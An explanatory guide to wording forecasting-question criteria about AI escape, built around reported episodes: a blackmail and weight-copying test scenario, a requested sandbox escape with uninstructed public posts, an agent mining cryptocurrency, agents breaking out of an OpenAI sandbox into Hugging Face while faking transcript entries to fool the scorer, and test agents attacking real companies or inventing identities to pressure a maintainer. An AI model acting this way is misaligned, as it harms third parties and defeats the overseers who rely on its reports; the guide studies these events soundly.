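# Writing resolution criteria for AI escape questions: excluding tests, requiring primary sources, and still catching real events

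## How an AI escape question gets resolved, and the two ways it can go wrong

A forecasting platform is a website that publishes questions about future events and collects probabilities for the answers. On Metaculus, users enter probabilities directly and earn points for accuracy. Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold are prediction markets, where users buy shares in an outcome and the price of a YES share serves as the probability. A person or body eventually has to declare each answer using the resolution criteria, a short text that sets out what must happen, by when and on what evidence.

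Some of these questions concern AI systems escaping their developers' control. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) opened in December 2024 with a deadline at the end of that month. Its 29 forecasters put the chance at about 5%, and Metaculus resolved the question No. Manifold hosts a version with the same wording and a 2033 deadline, and traders there have put the chance at 88%. Questions like these looked fairly hypothetical until July 2026, when OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

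"Escape" is a vague term, and the more technical "loss of control" is not much more precise. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves "loss of control" for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", which would exclude a break-in that staff notice and stop within days. But *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, points out that a chatbot getting round a guardrail is technically a loss-of-control event too. Question writers therefore have to write their own definition of the event.

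### The parts of a question

A question has a title, resolution criteria, fine print, a set of dates and a resolver.

Polymarket warns traders that a question's title describes it, while the rules define how it resolves. Different rules can lead to very different forecasts. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten estimated the probability for a question about AI-created songs at anywhere from about 80% to 5%, depending on the judging criteria. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* ask authors to make the title match the criteria for this reason.

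The resolver must follow the criteria. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract. If two forecasters read them carefully and still expect different things, one of them will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own. The fine print contains the detailed definitions, exclusions and edge cases. In Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data*, for example, it covers human intent. A breach does not count if someone told the AI to hack a particular lab, but it can count if the instruction was as broad as "improve our security". Many question writers also add a background section. On Metaculus, that section provides context and the criteria override it if the two conflict, so excluding tests in the background section probably has no effect.

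Each question has an open date, a close date (after which nobody can change a forecast) and a resolution date, when the author expects the outcome to be known. Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) opened in May 2025, closes on the last day of 2049 and is scheduled to resolve one day later. The resolution date is often a guess and does not bind Metaculus, so the text of the question has to state the period it covers.

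A writer can do little to fix a question once it is open. Metaculus strongly discourages changes after the open date because people have already forecast on the old wording. Polymarket may publish clarifications, but they cannot change the question's fundamental intent. A writer who forgot to exclude tests may not notice until the first doubtful headline appears, after the question has opened.

### Who declares the answer

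The resolver is the person, panel or voting system that applies the criteria and declares the result. The four platforms differ a good deal here:

- On Metaculus, the platform's administrators resolve questions at Metaculus' sole discretion, except for a few high-impact ones that go to a named individual or group, a Resolution Council.
- On Manifold, whoever created the question resolves it, and moderators overturn the result only in exceptional circumstances.
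- On Kalshi, the company determines the outcome from the contract's terms and the source named there, as Kalshi's *Market Outcomes* explains.
- On Polymarket, anyone can propose an answer by posting a bond, typically $750, and if others dispute two proposals in a row, holders of a crypto token called UMA vote on it.

Most of these resolvers work fast. Metaculus turns down questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it judges them important enough. On Polymarket, a proposed resolution stands if nobody disputes it within two hours, and a disputed one takes four to six days in all. Manifold asks creators to resolve promptly once the conditions are met, and if an active creator ignores a reminder for a day, a moderator may settle an obvious case. But Manifold tells its moderators to leave a doubtful resolution alone if it is defensible, "even if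 poorly". Few resolvers under these rules seem likely to work through a long technical report unless the criteria require it.

Some platforms can close a question without resolving it YES or NO. Metaculus can resolve a question as Ambiguous when the facts remain unclear, or annul it when the facts are clear but the question didn't provide for them. Neither outcome affects anyone's score. Kalshi can settle a market at its last traded price if it decides the outcome can't be resolved, according to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*. These options help when the evidence is confusing, but a question can still resolve incorrectly if the evidence looks clear and is wrong.

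### Tests, sandboxes and permissions

An evaluation is a test that a developer or outside tester runs to learn what a model can or will do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts assessments both before and after deployment as evaluations, so a deployed model can still be under evaluation. A red-team exercise is an evaluation in which testers try to bring out harmful or unwanted behaviour.

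Testers usually run such exercises in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from reaching anything outside it. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, includes a definition in which the environment keeps software away from all system resources except those it is authorised to use. This definition combines the technical barrier with the model's permissions. An escape question has to separate them, so here the sandbox is only the technical barrier, and the authorised boundary is the set of systems on which the model had permission to act in a given task.

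Leaving a sandbox and crossing the authorised boundary often happen separately. A tester may ask a model to break out of a sandbox onto a second machine that the tester also owns, and a model that succeeds has left the sandbox without crossing the boundary. An AI agent that a business has connected to the open internet may have no sandbox at all, but it still crosses the boundary if it logs in to a stranger's server. A model can also cross the boundary during an evaluation if a flaw in the sandbox lets it reach systems that nobody authorised it to use.

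A resolver normally needs a primary source to find out which of these happened. A primary source is a document by a party with direct knowledge of the event: the developer, the affected organisation, the tester or an official investigator. A news story about a tester's report is not a primary source, even if the newspaper is reputable.

### How a test becomes an escape

Take an invented headline: "AI copies itself to outside server to dodge shutdown".

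The story behind it, also invented, is a red-team exercise. A testing firm wants to know what a model does when it learns that its operators plan to replace it. The firm sets up two virtual machines, leaves the password for the second in a file on the first, and instructs the model to pursue its goal no matter what. It also plants a dummy file that looks like the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In three runs out of a hundred, the model copies the dummy to the second machine. The firm publishes the results and the set-up. After a journalist condenses the report and an editor shortens it again, the second virtual machine is described as an outside server.

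Real experiments provide plenty of material of this sort. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists attempted self-preservation, self-exfiltration (a model copying itself out of its developer's systems) and blackmail among the behaviours researchers have observed in controlled experiments, under specific circumstances that a headline is too short to describe.

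Suppose the question is "Will an AI system escape its developer's control before 2028?" and the criteria require credible media reports. A resolver who reads only the headline finds an AI system, an act that sounds like escape, a date before the deadline and a respectable outlet. Every condition appears to hold, so the resolver answers YES. The facts that would change the answer are in the tester's description of the set-up, but the criteria don't require anyone to read it, so the resolver hasn't been especially careless. The 2024 Metaculus title makes this problem worse because it requires only that an AI system "be reported" to have gained access, so a mistaken report would count on a literal reading.

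### False YES and false NO

An AI escape question can go wrong by resolving YES when the event it was meant to track did not happen (a false YES), or NO when the event did happen (a false NO).

A false YES and a false NO both score forecasters against the wrong outcome. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines a scoring rule as a function that takes a prediction and an outcome and returns a number. In practice, the outcome is whatever the resolver declared. One common rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with YES as 1 and NO as 0, so lower is better. Someone who gave 5% to an escape that never happened should score 0.0025, but a false YES changes that to 0.9025. Someone who gave 90% to an escape that did happen should score 0.01, but a false NO changes that to 0.81. The aggregate that Metaculus computed from its users' forecasts scored 0.107 on questions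 that resolved in 2021. On Polymarket, a winning share pays $1 and a losing share pays nothing, so a wrong resolution gives the entire payout to the wrong side. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* recounts a case in which Polymarket relied on a map edit to rule that Russia had taken a Ukrainian town, and the map's publisher later disowned the edit.

Platforms lose trust and some of their users when resolutions are unclear. In a reply to *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a member of Manifold's team acknowledged that the problem was turning some people away.

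People who rely on the forecast start paying earlier, before anyone has resolved anything, because sensible forecasters predict the ruling and not the event. Let p be the true chance of an escape, a the chance of a false YES if no escape happens, and b the chance of a false NO if one does. The best forecast of a YES ruling is then

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

If, for example, p is 5%, a is 10% and b is 40%, the forecast should be 3% plus 9.5%, or 12.5%. A policy analyst who reads that as the chance of an escape would overestimate it by a factor of 2.5, because about three quarters of the figure is the chance that somebody misreads a test. If better drafting cuts a to 1%, the forecast drops to about 4%, close to the true 5%.

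Missed events matter more when the event is likely. With p at 60% and the original error rates, the forecast is 40%, twenty points too low, because of missed events. Question writers had good reason to worry mainly about false YES when an escape looked remote. After July 2026 that priority is harder to defend, at least for questions that count a break-in like the Hugging Face one.

### Clear questions that track the wrong thing

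Vagueness is one part of the problem. To check for it, Metaculus recommends the clairvoyance test, which it credits to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who could see the future could say definitively whether its criteria had been met. One of Metaculus's examples of a question that does not clearly pass is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?", since nobody has settled how to tell one kind of AI goal from another.

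But a question can pass the test and still be bad. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, Gil's 2021 post for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, distinguishes ambiguous questions from misaligned ones. An ambiguous question leaves it unclear which outcomes count. A misaligned question may be perfectly clear, but its literal wording doesn't match what the person asking wanted to know.

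Gil's example is a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The exchange, Tradesports, had named the US Department of Defense as the source that would confirm a missile leaving North Korean airspace. North Korea launched the missile, but the Department told the exchange it would make no statement because such details were a matter of national intelligence, so Tradesports resolved the contract NO. The question was clear enough for a clairvoyant to answer. Gil does not think the drafting was obviously wrong, since the Department tends to make statements after launches, and suspects that traders were forecasting the launch itself. If so, the price was useful to people who consulted it, but the traders who were right about the missile lost money. An AI developer might be just as unwilling to comment on a breach.

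*Best practices for question writing*, a guide by the forecasting project Parallel Forecast, describes two more problems that can occur even when a question is clearly worded. One is spurious resolution, in which an edge case fits the question's wording but not its intent. In one of the guide's examples, a question about loss of life in the contested South China Sea resolves YES because a battleship accidentally runs over a fishing boat. The invented headline above would cause an escape question to resolve spuriously.

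Trivial pathways arise when a question's answer depends on something unrelated to the uncertainty its author cared about. Parallel Forecast describes a question on when an AI agent would play Angry Birds at a superhuman level, which turned out to depend on whether anyone competent would try. An escape question that counts test results has the same weakness, because forecasters have to guess how many red-team reports the laboratories will publish. One that counts only what developers admit depends on their communications policy. In either case, even a correct resolution would provide little information about the risk.

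There is a real disagreement about the cure. Metaculus wants tight criteria that leave little room for discretion. Gil argues that where a clear text is likely to miss its target, some ambiguity can help, because a trusted arbiter can then rule by the spirit of the question. For an escape question his argument is strongest where the arbiter has expertise and time, as a Resolution Council might. It is much weaker for token holders who have about two days to vote, and it offers no comfort to a forecaster who cannot tell how the arbiter leans. Tighter text has its own price, though. Metaculus itself notes that a high burden of proof tips a question towards No, and most of what a drafter adds to keep out false reports raises that burden. The drafter has four main devices:

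- An exclusion of evaluation settings keeps the results of tests from counting.
- A source hierarchy ranks the documents that can decide the question and settles which prevails in a conflict.
- A confirmation requirement holds back a YES until a named kind of party affirms the facts.
- A settling period puts a fixed wait between the first qualifying report and the resolution, so that corrections can arrive.

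## Collecting real episodes to test a draft against

A drafter can test these devices on events whose facts are already known. Seven episodes from 2025 and 2026 work well for this. They range from a wholly fictional scenario to the break-in at Hugging Face, and careful people disagree about several of the cases in between. It is best to decide which episodes should count before writing any criteria, because a drafter who writes a clause first may be tempted to conclude that whatever it excludes never mattered much.

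The two most important facts in each case are which systems the AI affected and who had allowed it to do what. The primary sources usually give both, sometimes in a footnote.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a system card, a document describing how it tested the model. In one group of tests, Anthropic asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Emails in the test implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an extramarital affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair, and did so in 84% of runs even when the emails implied that its replacement shared its values and was more capable.

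Nobody told the model to blackmail anyone, but Anthropic had designed the scenario so that its only options were blackmail and accepting replacement. Anthropic noted that when the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. The company, the engineer and the affair were all invented, so no real person received a threat.

The headline of Nolan (2025), *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*, doesn't indicate that the episode was a test, but the summary directly beneath it mentions "a fictional test". Reading one more sentence is not always enough to find this out. The same system card describes a few runs in which the model took fictional opportunities to copy its weights to an outside server. One published transcript includes output reporting that file after file had transmitted successfully. Someone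 who saw only that transcript could easily conclude that the model had really copied its weights to the server.

An escape question should treat all of this as a NO.

### A sandbox exit that the tester requested

The second episode is harder because the model did some of what it was told and then went further. In 2026 Anthropic described a test of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in which another program, playing the part of a user, told the model to try to escape from a secured sandbox computer and find a way to message the researcher running the evaluation. The model succeeded, gaining broad internet access from a machine that Anthropic had meant to reach only a few chosen services, and the researcher received an unexpected email while in a park.

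Up to that point the model had followed instructions. Then, without being asked, it posted details of its method on several websites that were hard to find but technically public. Anthropic's heading for the episode mentions both parts: "Leaking information as part of a requested sandbox escape".

Anthropic wrote in a footnote that the incident did not demonstrate a full escape from containment, because the model did not show that it could reach its own weights or any of Anthropic's internal systems. The sandbox computer was separate from the system that ran the model and held its weights.

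The tester had asked the AI both to get out and to send the email. But according to an item on the Chinese portal NetEase, the researchers expected the AI "to stay put", and it found a way out and emailed the researcher although "No one told it to do this". A resolver relying on that item would have good grounds to resolve the question YES, which would be wrong.

The system card also contains a less famous finding that bears more directly on an escape question. While training the same model, Anthropic noticed that it sometimes got round network restrictions without being asked and downloaded data from the internet that let it cheat on a task. The model tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. Anthropic found that it used the same method as in the requested escape, and used its access only to complete its task. A drafter who dismisses the park email as a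 stunt should still decide whether these episodes count.

### Cryptocurrency mining during training

Alibaba's case also comes from training. Researchers there built ROME, an AI agent for programming and similar work, and reported the episode in a short passage of their technical paper. Alibaba Cloud's firewall had raised alerts about traffic from the training servers, and the team at first suspected an ordinary security breach. They then matched the alerts to periods when the agent was using software tools. They reported that the agent had diverted some of the graphics processors (GPUs) assigned to training to mine cryptocurrency, and had opened a connection to an outside machine. No prompt had included instructions to do either, and the researchers described the behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

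The hardware and electricity were real but belonged to the developer, and no outside company is known to have been broken into. Whether the episode counts therefore depends on whether the question covers an AI misusing any system without permission or only systems that belong to someone other than its developer. The episode also happened during training, not testing, so it's unclear whether a clause that mentions only tests would exclude it.

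### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation in which an AI agent has to exploit a flaw in a target program and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its released models. OpenAI intended them to have no internet access and no contact with each other.

According to OpenAI's August 26 technical report, agents reached the internet from July 8 through a flaw in an internal server that supplied them with software packages. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's production workers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Along the way they took over someone's application on the cloud platform Modal and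 used a customer's account on another service that OpenAI did not name. On July 19 agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was commercially available.

When Hugging Face reported an intrusion on July 16, OpenAI didn't yet know that its models were responsible. OpenAI noticed a problem on July 19 through alerts in its own systems, connected the two events on July 20, and made this public on July 21.

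The agents had permission to attack the targets OpenAI had assigned them, but not Hugging Face, and some recognised this in their written reasoning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent's remark that using a leaked credential against a third party was "arguably unauthorized". Another paused, reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and a fellow agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

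OpenAI also invited outsiders to study the agents' behaviour. Two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days there. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and roughly 1,200 of them found an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 that had spent at least four hours on the board when the attack began, over 90% took part.

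Many of these agents had tasks impossible to solve as specified. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, and they went into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about that scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

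METR also found that agents had faked entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts (about 7%), so that they appeared to run one command while actually running another. The examples METR found were small tests, and in the cases it saw, the fakes were aimed at the automated scorer rather than people. Still, they matter because transcripts are normally the best evidence of what an agent did.

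The investigation has limits that matter to a resolver. OpenAI set the period it covered, June 26 to July 13, and could redact non-public information, though the investigators said they had disclosed any redaction important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They could not query the research model that drove the attack, and they delegated much of the reading to AI agents they called "often-unreliable". They acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but they stood by their conclusions.

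METR did not assess how far the break-in went or how well OpenAI responded, and had not seen OpenAI's technical report before it came out. METR's findings are therefore good independent evidence about the agents' behaviour and reasoning, but not about details such as the 41 workers, which come from OpenAI's own investigation.

### Tests with an open internet connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look through its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The six runs affected three organisations and all took place in evaluations built by an outside tester, Irregular. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between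 the two companies had left the connection open.

The three models behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company whose name matched the web domain of a real one. In four separate runs it attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it did not stop on that account.
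- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful package to PyPI, the public registry for software written in Python. In about an hour 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to go further into the company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model could not reach its fictional target and broke into a real company's application instead. It stopped after concluding that the application was real.

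The two organisations Anthropic had reached by publication had not noticed anything. Without the review, these break-ins might never have become public.

The first review also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, bringing the total to seven runs. A much wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else of similar severity. The later account also adds that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, both of which the July report omitted.

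OpenAI also had a case with the same tester, Irregular, which notified it on July 29. OpenAI (2026) published an account on August 4. Here too, the models were instructed to find hidden information in a simulated environment, and the prompt ruled out internet access, but somebody had left a connection open by mistake. The fictional target's name matched a real domain, and a model exploited the real website, then used credentials it had found to operate the site.

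This sounds very much like the Opus 4.7 case. Neither developer has named the site, so an outsider cannot tell whether both developers' models attacked the same one. This makes no difference for most escape questions, but a question about how many organisations AI systems have broken into would need a rule for how to resolve if nobody can determine the number.

### Internet access on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately left internet access on for agents during a hacking challenge on simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff wanted agents to be able to download tools and work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. They ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

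Seventeen of the actions came from Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Mythos 5 rate is hardly comparable to Anthropic's much lower figure of six in 141,006, because AISI gave its agents a hard challenge with internet access in every run. In some runs, a badly configured prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed.

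In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm to anyone but noted that some actions had limited effects outside the test.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and shut everything down within about an hour. AISI also published first.

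The agents' authorisation is less clear here than in the other cases. By OpenAI's account, AISI meant to authorise attacks only on the simulated networks, and the prompt named those networks and listed several other systems as off limits. But AISI had not told the agents how they could and could not use the internet.

### The seven episodes side by side

| Episode | Systems affected | Owner | Instructed? | Route out | First to report |
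|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Claude Opus 4, blackmail | Simulated | Nobody; the company was fictional | No, but the scenario left only one alternative | None | Anthropic |
| 2. Claude Mythos Preview, sandbox exit | Real | Anthropic; operators of public websites | Exit and email yes, public posts no | Control circumvented | Anthropic |
| 3. ROME, cryptocurrency mining | Real | Alibaba | No | Control circumvented, by the researchers' account | Alibaba's researchers |
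| 4. OpenAI models, Hugging Face | Real | Hugging Face, OpenAI, users of two other services | Attack on assigned targets yes, on these systems no | Control circumvented | Hugging Face for the intrusion, OpenAI for its models' role |
| 5. Claude models, Irregular | Real | Three organisations, plus the third parties in the fourth incident | Attack on a fictional target yes, on real systems no | Opened by mistake | Anthropic |
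| 6. AISI's cyber tests | Real, alongside the simulated networks | GitHub, its users and other online services | Attack on simulated networks yes, on outsiders no | Open by design | AISI |
| 7. OpenAI models, Irregular | Real | Owner of one website | Attack on a fictional target yes, on a real site no | Opened by mistake | Irregular, privately; OpenAI publicly |

The column on instructions is the least clear-cut. In five of the seven episodes, someone had told the model to break into something, and the model then went further than instructed or targeted the wrong party. Answering "was it instructed?" with a plain yes or no would be misleading in all five.

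### Were these escapes?

People have argued about whether "escape" is the right word for the last four episodes. Some see AI systems getting away from the people responsible for them, while others see testers who told models to hack, removed the safeguards and failed to isolate the test environment.

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best case for "escape". OpenAI had put controls between the agents and the internet, and the agents got past them by finding a previously unknown flaw. They kept going for days without OpenAI realising. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the agents as escaping OpenAI's control. Anthropic wrote that its competitor's models "had escaped an isolated test environment". OpenAI said instead that its models had circumvented controls, but it called the incident a "warning shot" and stressed that no human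 had directed the agents' dangerous actions. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, agreed that it was a major warning shot and thought it might be the last.

Journalists used similar language for the other cases. Scientific American's headline *AI agents went rogue again* refers to AISI's tests. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) applies "rogue" to OpenAI's models and "hacked" to Anthropic's.

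AISI said that no model had escaped its sandbox, since it had deliberately allowed internet access. OpenAI similarly said that its Irregular case involved no sophisticated sandbox escape. Waseem Ahmed, an engineering manager at the company Secure, told SecurityBrief UK that "'AI went rogue' misses it", because the agent in the AISI case was pursuing the hard challenge it had been given. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) held the humans responsible, writing that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". By the time of the Irregular case, he had created an "accidental-cyberattacks" tag to track such incidents.

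The argument has some force even for Hugging Face. OpenAI's first public statement described the test environment as "highly isolated", but it was connected to a shared server that could fetch packages from outside. There had also been warnings. During training runs in May, agents had already reached the internet, and some had used leaked credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. An internal team saw some of the disallowed internet access in late May. In late June, on-call staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7 after a partial fix, and agents were back on the internet the next day. *An AI security facepalm*, published by the consultancy Forrester, concluded that neither the benchmark nor the sandbox had kept the models inside the intended boundary.

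Both descriptions can be true of the same event. OpenAI built a leaky test, and its models broke out of it. For the Irregular cases, "escape" does seem like the wrong word, at least in the narrow sense of defeating a barrier, because there was no barrier. But the owners of the affected systems had not agreed to anything, and it makes little difference to them whether the models had to defeat a barrier to reach those systems.

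A deeper disagreement concerns what the models believed. In July Anthropic argued that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure in the model's own goals or conduct, because Claude had been told that it was in a simulation and had "arguably reasonably" treated real systems as part of the exercise. Its researchers later re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more readily, but its behaviour did not meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness, and regrets making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

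The research model's decision to stop its attack also seems less reassuring, because the model continued the attack in most of the new runs when Anthropic re-ran the episode. It may have stopped the first time by luck.

A criterion that depended on whether the model knew its target was real could therefore have given one answer in July and another later, even though the underlying events hadn't changed. Who owned the systems is a much more stable fact, and nobody in this dispute contests it. Drafters probably lose little by using the word "escape" in the title but not in the criteria.

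### "In a test" and "not real"

Six of the seven episodes happened during evaluations, and the seventh happened during training. Only the blackmail scenario was entirely simulated.

Whether an episode was real depends on what the model's actions reached, not on why somebody ran the model. A test can have real effects if it has a working connection to anything outside it, whether the model forced that connection, a contractor forgot to close it or the testers wanted it there. Hugging Face, for example, had to replace credentials that were stolen during an evaluation. People tend to treat "it happened in a test" and "it was not real" as the same objection. For a long time they nearly were, because a typical test put a model in a closed environment with invented targets.

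Conversely, an episode can occur outside an evaluation and still affect nothing real. For example, a user might role-play a breakout with an ordinary deployed chatbot and post the conversation online.

If the question is meant to track AI systems acting on real systems against their owners' wishes and without instructions to do so, the blackmail scenario is a clear NO and the Hugging Face episode is a clear YES. The Mythos Preview test is best treated as a NO, because a tester requested the exit and the public posts, though unwelcome, did not involve breaking into anyone's systems. ROME is a YES if the question includes the developer's own machines and a NO if it covers only those of third parties.

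The two Irregular cases should probably resolve YES, because models took credentials or data from organisations that had no part in the test. A drafter who cares only about models defeating their containment could reasonably disagree. AISI's tests are the hardest of the seven to resolve. The agents targeted real people, and GitHub confirmed that some of their actions had violated its terms of service, but the serious attempts failed. The drafter has to choose whether attempts count or only successful access, and the answer depends on that choice.

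## Wording the exclusion of tests

A drafter can exclude tests in a sentence or two of fine print. The exclusion may depend on where an event happened, which systems it affected, whether the developer had released the model, or what task the model had been given. Some drafters also add an exception for tests that turn out to be real breaches. The wording changes the answer for most of the seven episodes.

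An exclusion can only remove events from those that count. An event that isn't excluded must still meet the question's definition, which in most of what follows is an AI system gaining access to a computer system without the owner's permission.

### By setting

The simplest exclusion covers everything that happens during a test:

> Events that occur during an evaluation, red-team exercise or other safety test do not count.

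Metaculus has a question, copied in Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* series, on whether an AI will scam someone out of $500 or more before 2030. The scam must occur "in the wild", and the results of red-teaming and other safety testing don't count. An incident inside an AI company still counts if the behaviour came from an accident unrelated to safety testing and affected a real person.

This wording is quick to apply because the resolver needs only one fact, which nobody disputes and which usually appears near the top of a report.

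But the clause produces a false NO on the Hugging Face break-in. The first sentence of OpenAI's technical report places the events "during internal cybersecurity evaluations", and a resolver applying the clause could stop reading there. The rest of that sentence describes models getting around the controls that isolated them from the internet, but the clause makes that irrelevant.

The exception in the scam question would not help much with a case like this. In AISI's tests, an agent invented identities to press a software maintainer. If it had instead cheated the maintainer out of $1,000, the victim would be real, but the answer would still be NO because the accident would be related to testing. A trader could reply that a hacking challenge measures capability and isn't a "safety" test. The fine print doesn't define the term, so the resolver would have to decide whether the challenge counts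 as one.

Of the seven episodes, only ROME would still count under a clause that excludes events by their setting, because it happened in training. A question with this clause could therefore count an agent that mined cryptocurrency on its own developer's hardware but exclude break-ins at several outside companies, which is probably not what anyone wants.

The clause also distorts forecasts made before anything happens. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a real break-in before the deadline, and two thirds of such break-ins would start in an evaluation. Even if the resolver makes no other mistakes, the best forecast is 10%. The two-thirds figure is invented, but all four episodes in which models targeted outsiders' systems began in evaluations.

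Excluding events by setting makes sense for someone who only wants to know how AI systems behave in ordinary use. That is a narrower question than whether they escape, and its title should make this clear.

### By deployment status

Other questions never mention tests and require instead that the AI be "deployed":

> A deployed AI system must gain unauthorised access to another organisation's computer system.

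The word "deployed" excludes models still in training, and it might also exclude models that a developer uses only internally. Readers can easily miss this because the word looks like background description.

"Deployed" also has several meanings. It can mean that customers can use the model, that somebody is using it for real work, or that the copy involved was doing ordinary work at the time. Of the two models behind the Hugging Face break-in, only GPT-5.6 Sol had a version on sale. If having a version on sale is enough, Sol qualifies, and the resolver has to work out which model did what. If the copy itself had to be in ordinary use, neither model qualifies. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, calls these same agents "internally deployed", so a forecaster who uses the word that way would expect both to qualify.

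Requiring that the model be deployed is a poor substitute for excluding tests. If a developer's unreleased coding agent broke into a supplier's network during ordinary work, the requirement would probably exclude the incident, even though nobody was testing anything. A red-team exercise on a commercial model, however, can meet the requirement if "deployed" only means that the model is on sale.

Drafters can avoid the problem by defining the AI by what it can do. A Manifold market on agents causing serious damage to a major company defines an agent as a language model or similar system set up so that it can execute commands or code. A drafter who wants to be safe can add a sentence:

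> "AI system" includes models that the developer has not released and models still in training.

### By instruction

An exclusion by instruction removes behaviour that somebody asked for:

> Behaviour that testers instructed the AI system to carry out does not count.

A clause that excludes actions the tester requested works well for the Mythos Preview test, in which the tester asked for the sandbox exit. It works badly for the blackmail scenario, because nobody told Claude Opus 4 to blackmail anyone. If the question covers misbehaviour in general, a threat against a fictional engineer would count despite the clause.

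The same thing can happen with hacking. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports AISI's finding that all five frontier models it tested tried to cheat on cyber evaluations, at rates of 8% to 14%, which AISI considers a lower bound. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a system other than the intended target in about half of its cheating runs. Attacking the wrong system is therefore fairly common in tests. Since it is uninstructed by definition, it would count under this clause even if that system were in the same laboratory.

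The clause is most difficult to apply when a model has instructions to attack one target and attacks another in the real world. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, had to attack a fictional company whose name matched a real company's domain. There are at least three reasonable ways to describe its instructions:

- If the instruction was to hack a company, the model followed it.
- If the instruction was to attack the company with that name, the model arguably followed it too.
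- If the instruction was to attack the simulated machines that the tester had set up, the model did something else.

The Hugging Face case has a milder form of the same ambiguity, because nobody had mentioned Hugging Face as a target. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* treats that case as an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a model pursues a goal in ways its developers did not intend. It also cites OpenAI's description of the model as "hyperfocused" on its assigned challenge. A resolver could take this as evidence that the model was following its instructions too hard, or that it had stopped following them.

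If an attack counted as instructed only when the owner of the attacked system had agreed to it, the Opus 4.7 case would be settled, but the question would resolve YES on ordinary crime, which is a worse problem. A criminal who tells an AI to rob a bank doesn't have the bank's consent, so the robbery would count as uninstructed.

It works better to ask what the people involved meant to happen:

> A break-in does not count if a person meant the AI system to get into the system it entered.

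This excludes the bank robbery and the requested sandbox exit, but not the Opus 4.7 break-ins, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular meant the model to touch a real company. Testers' intentions are also much easier to establish than a model's beliefs, since testers can be asked and usually have a written plan.

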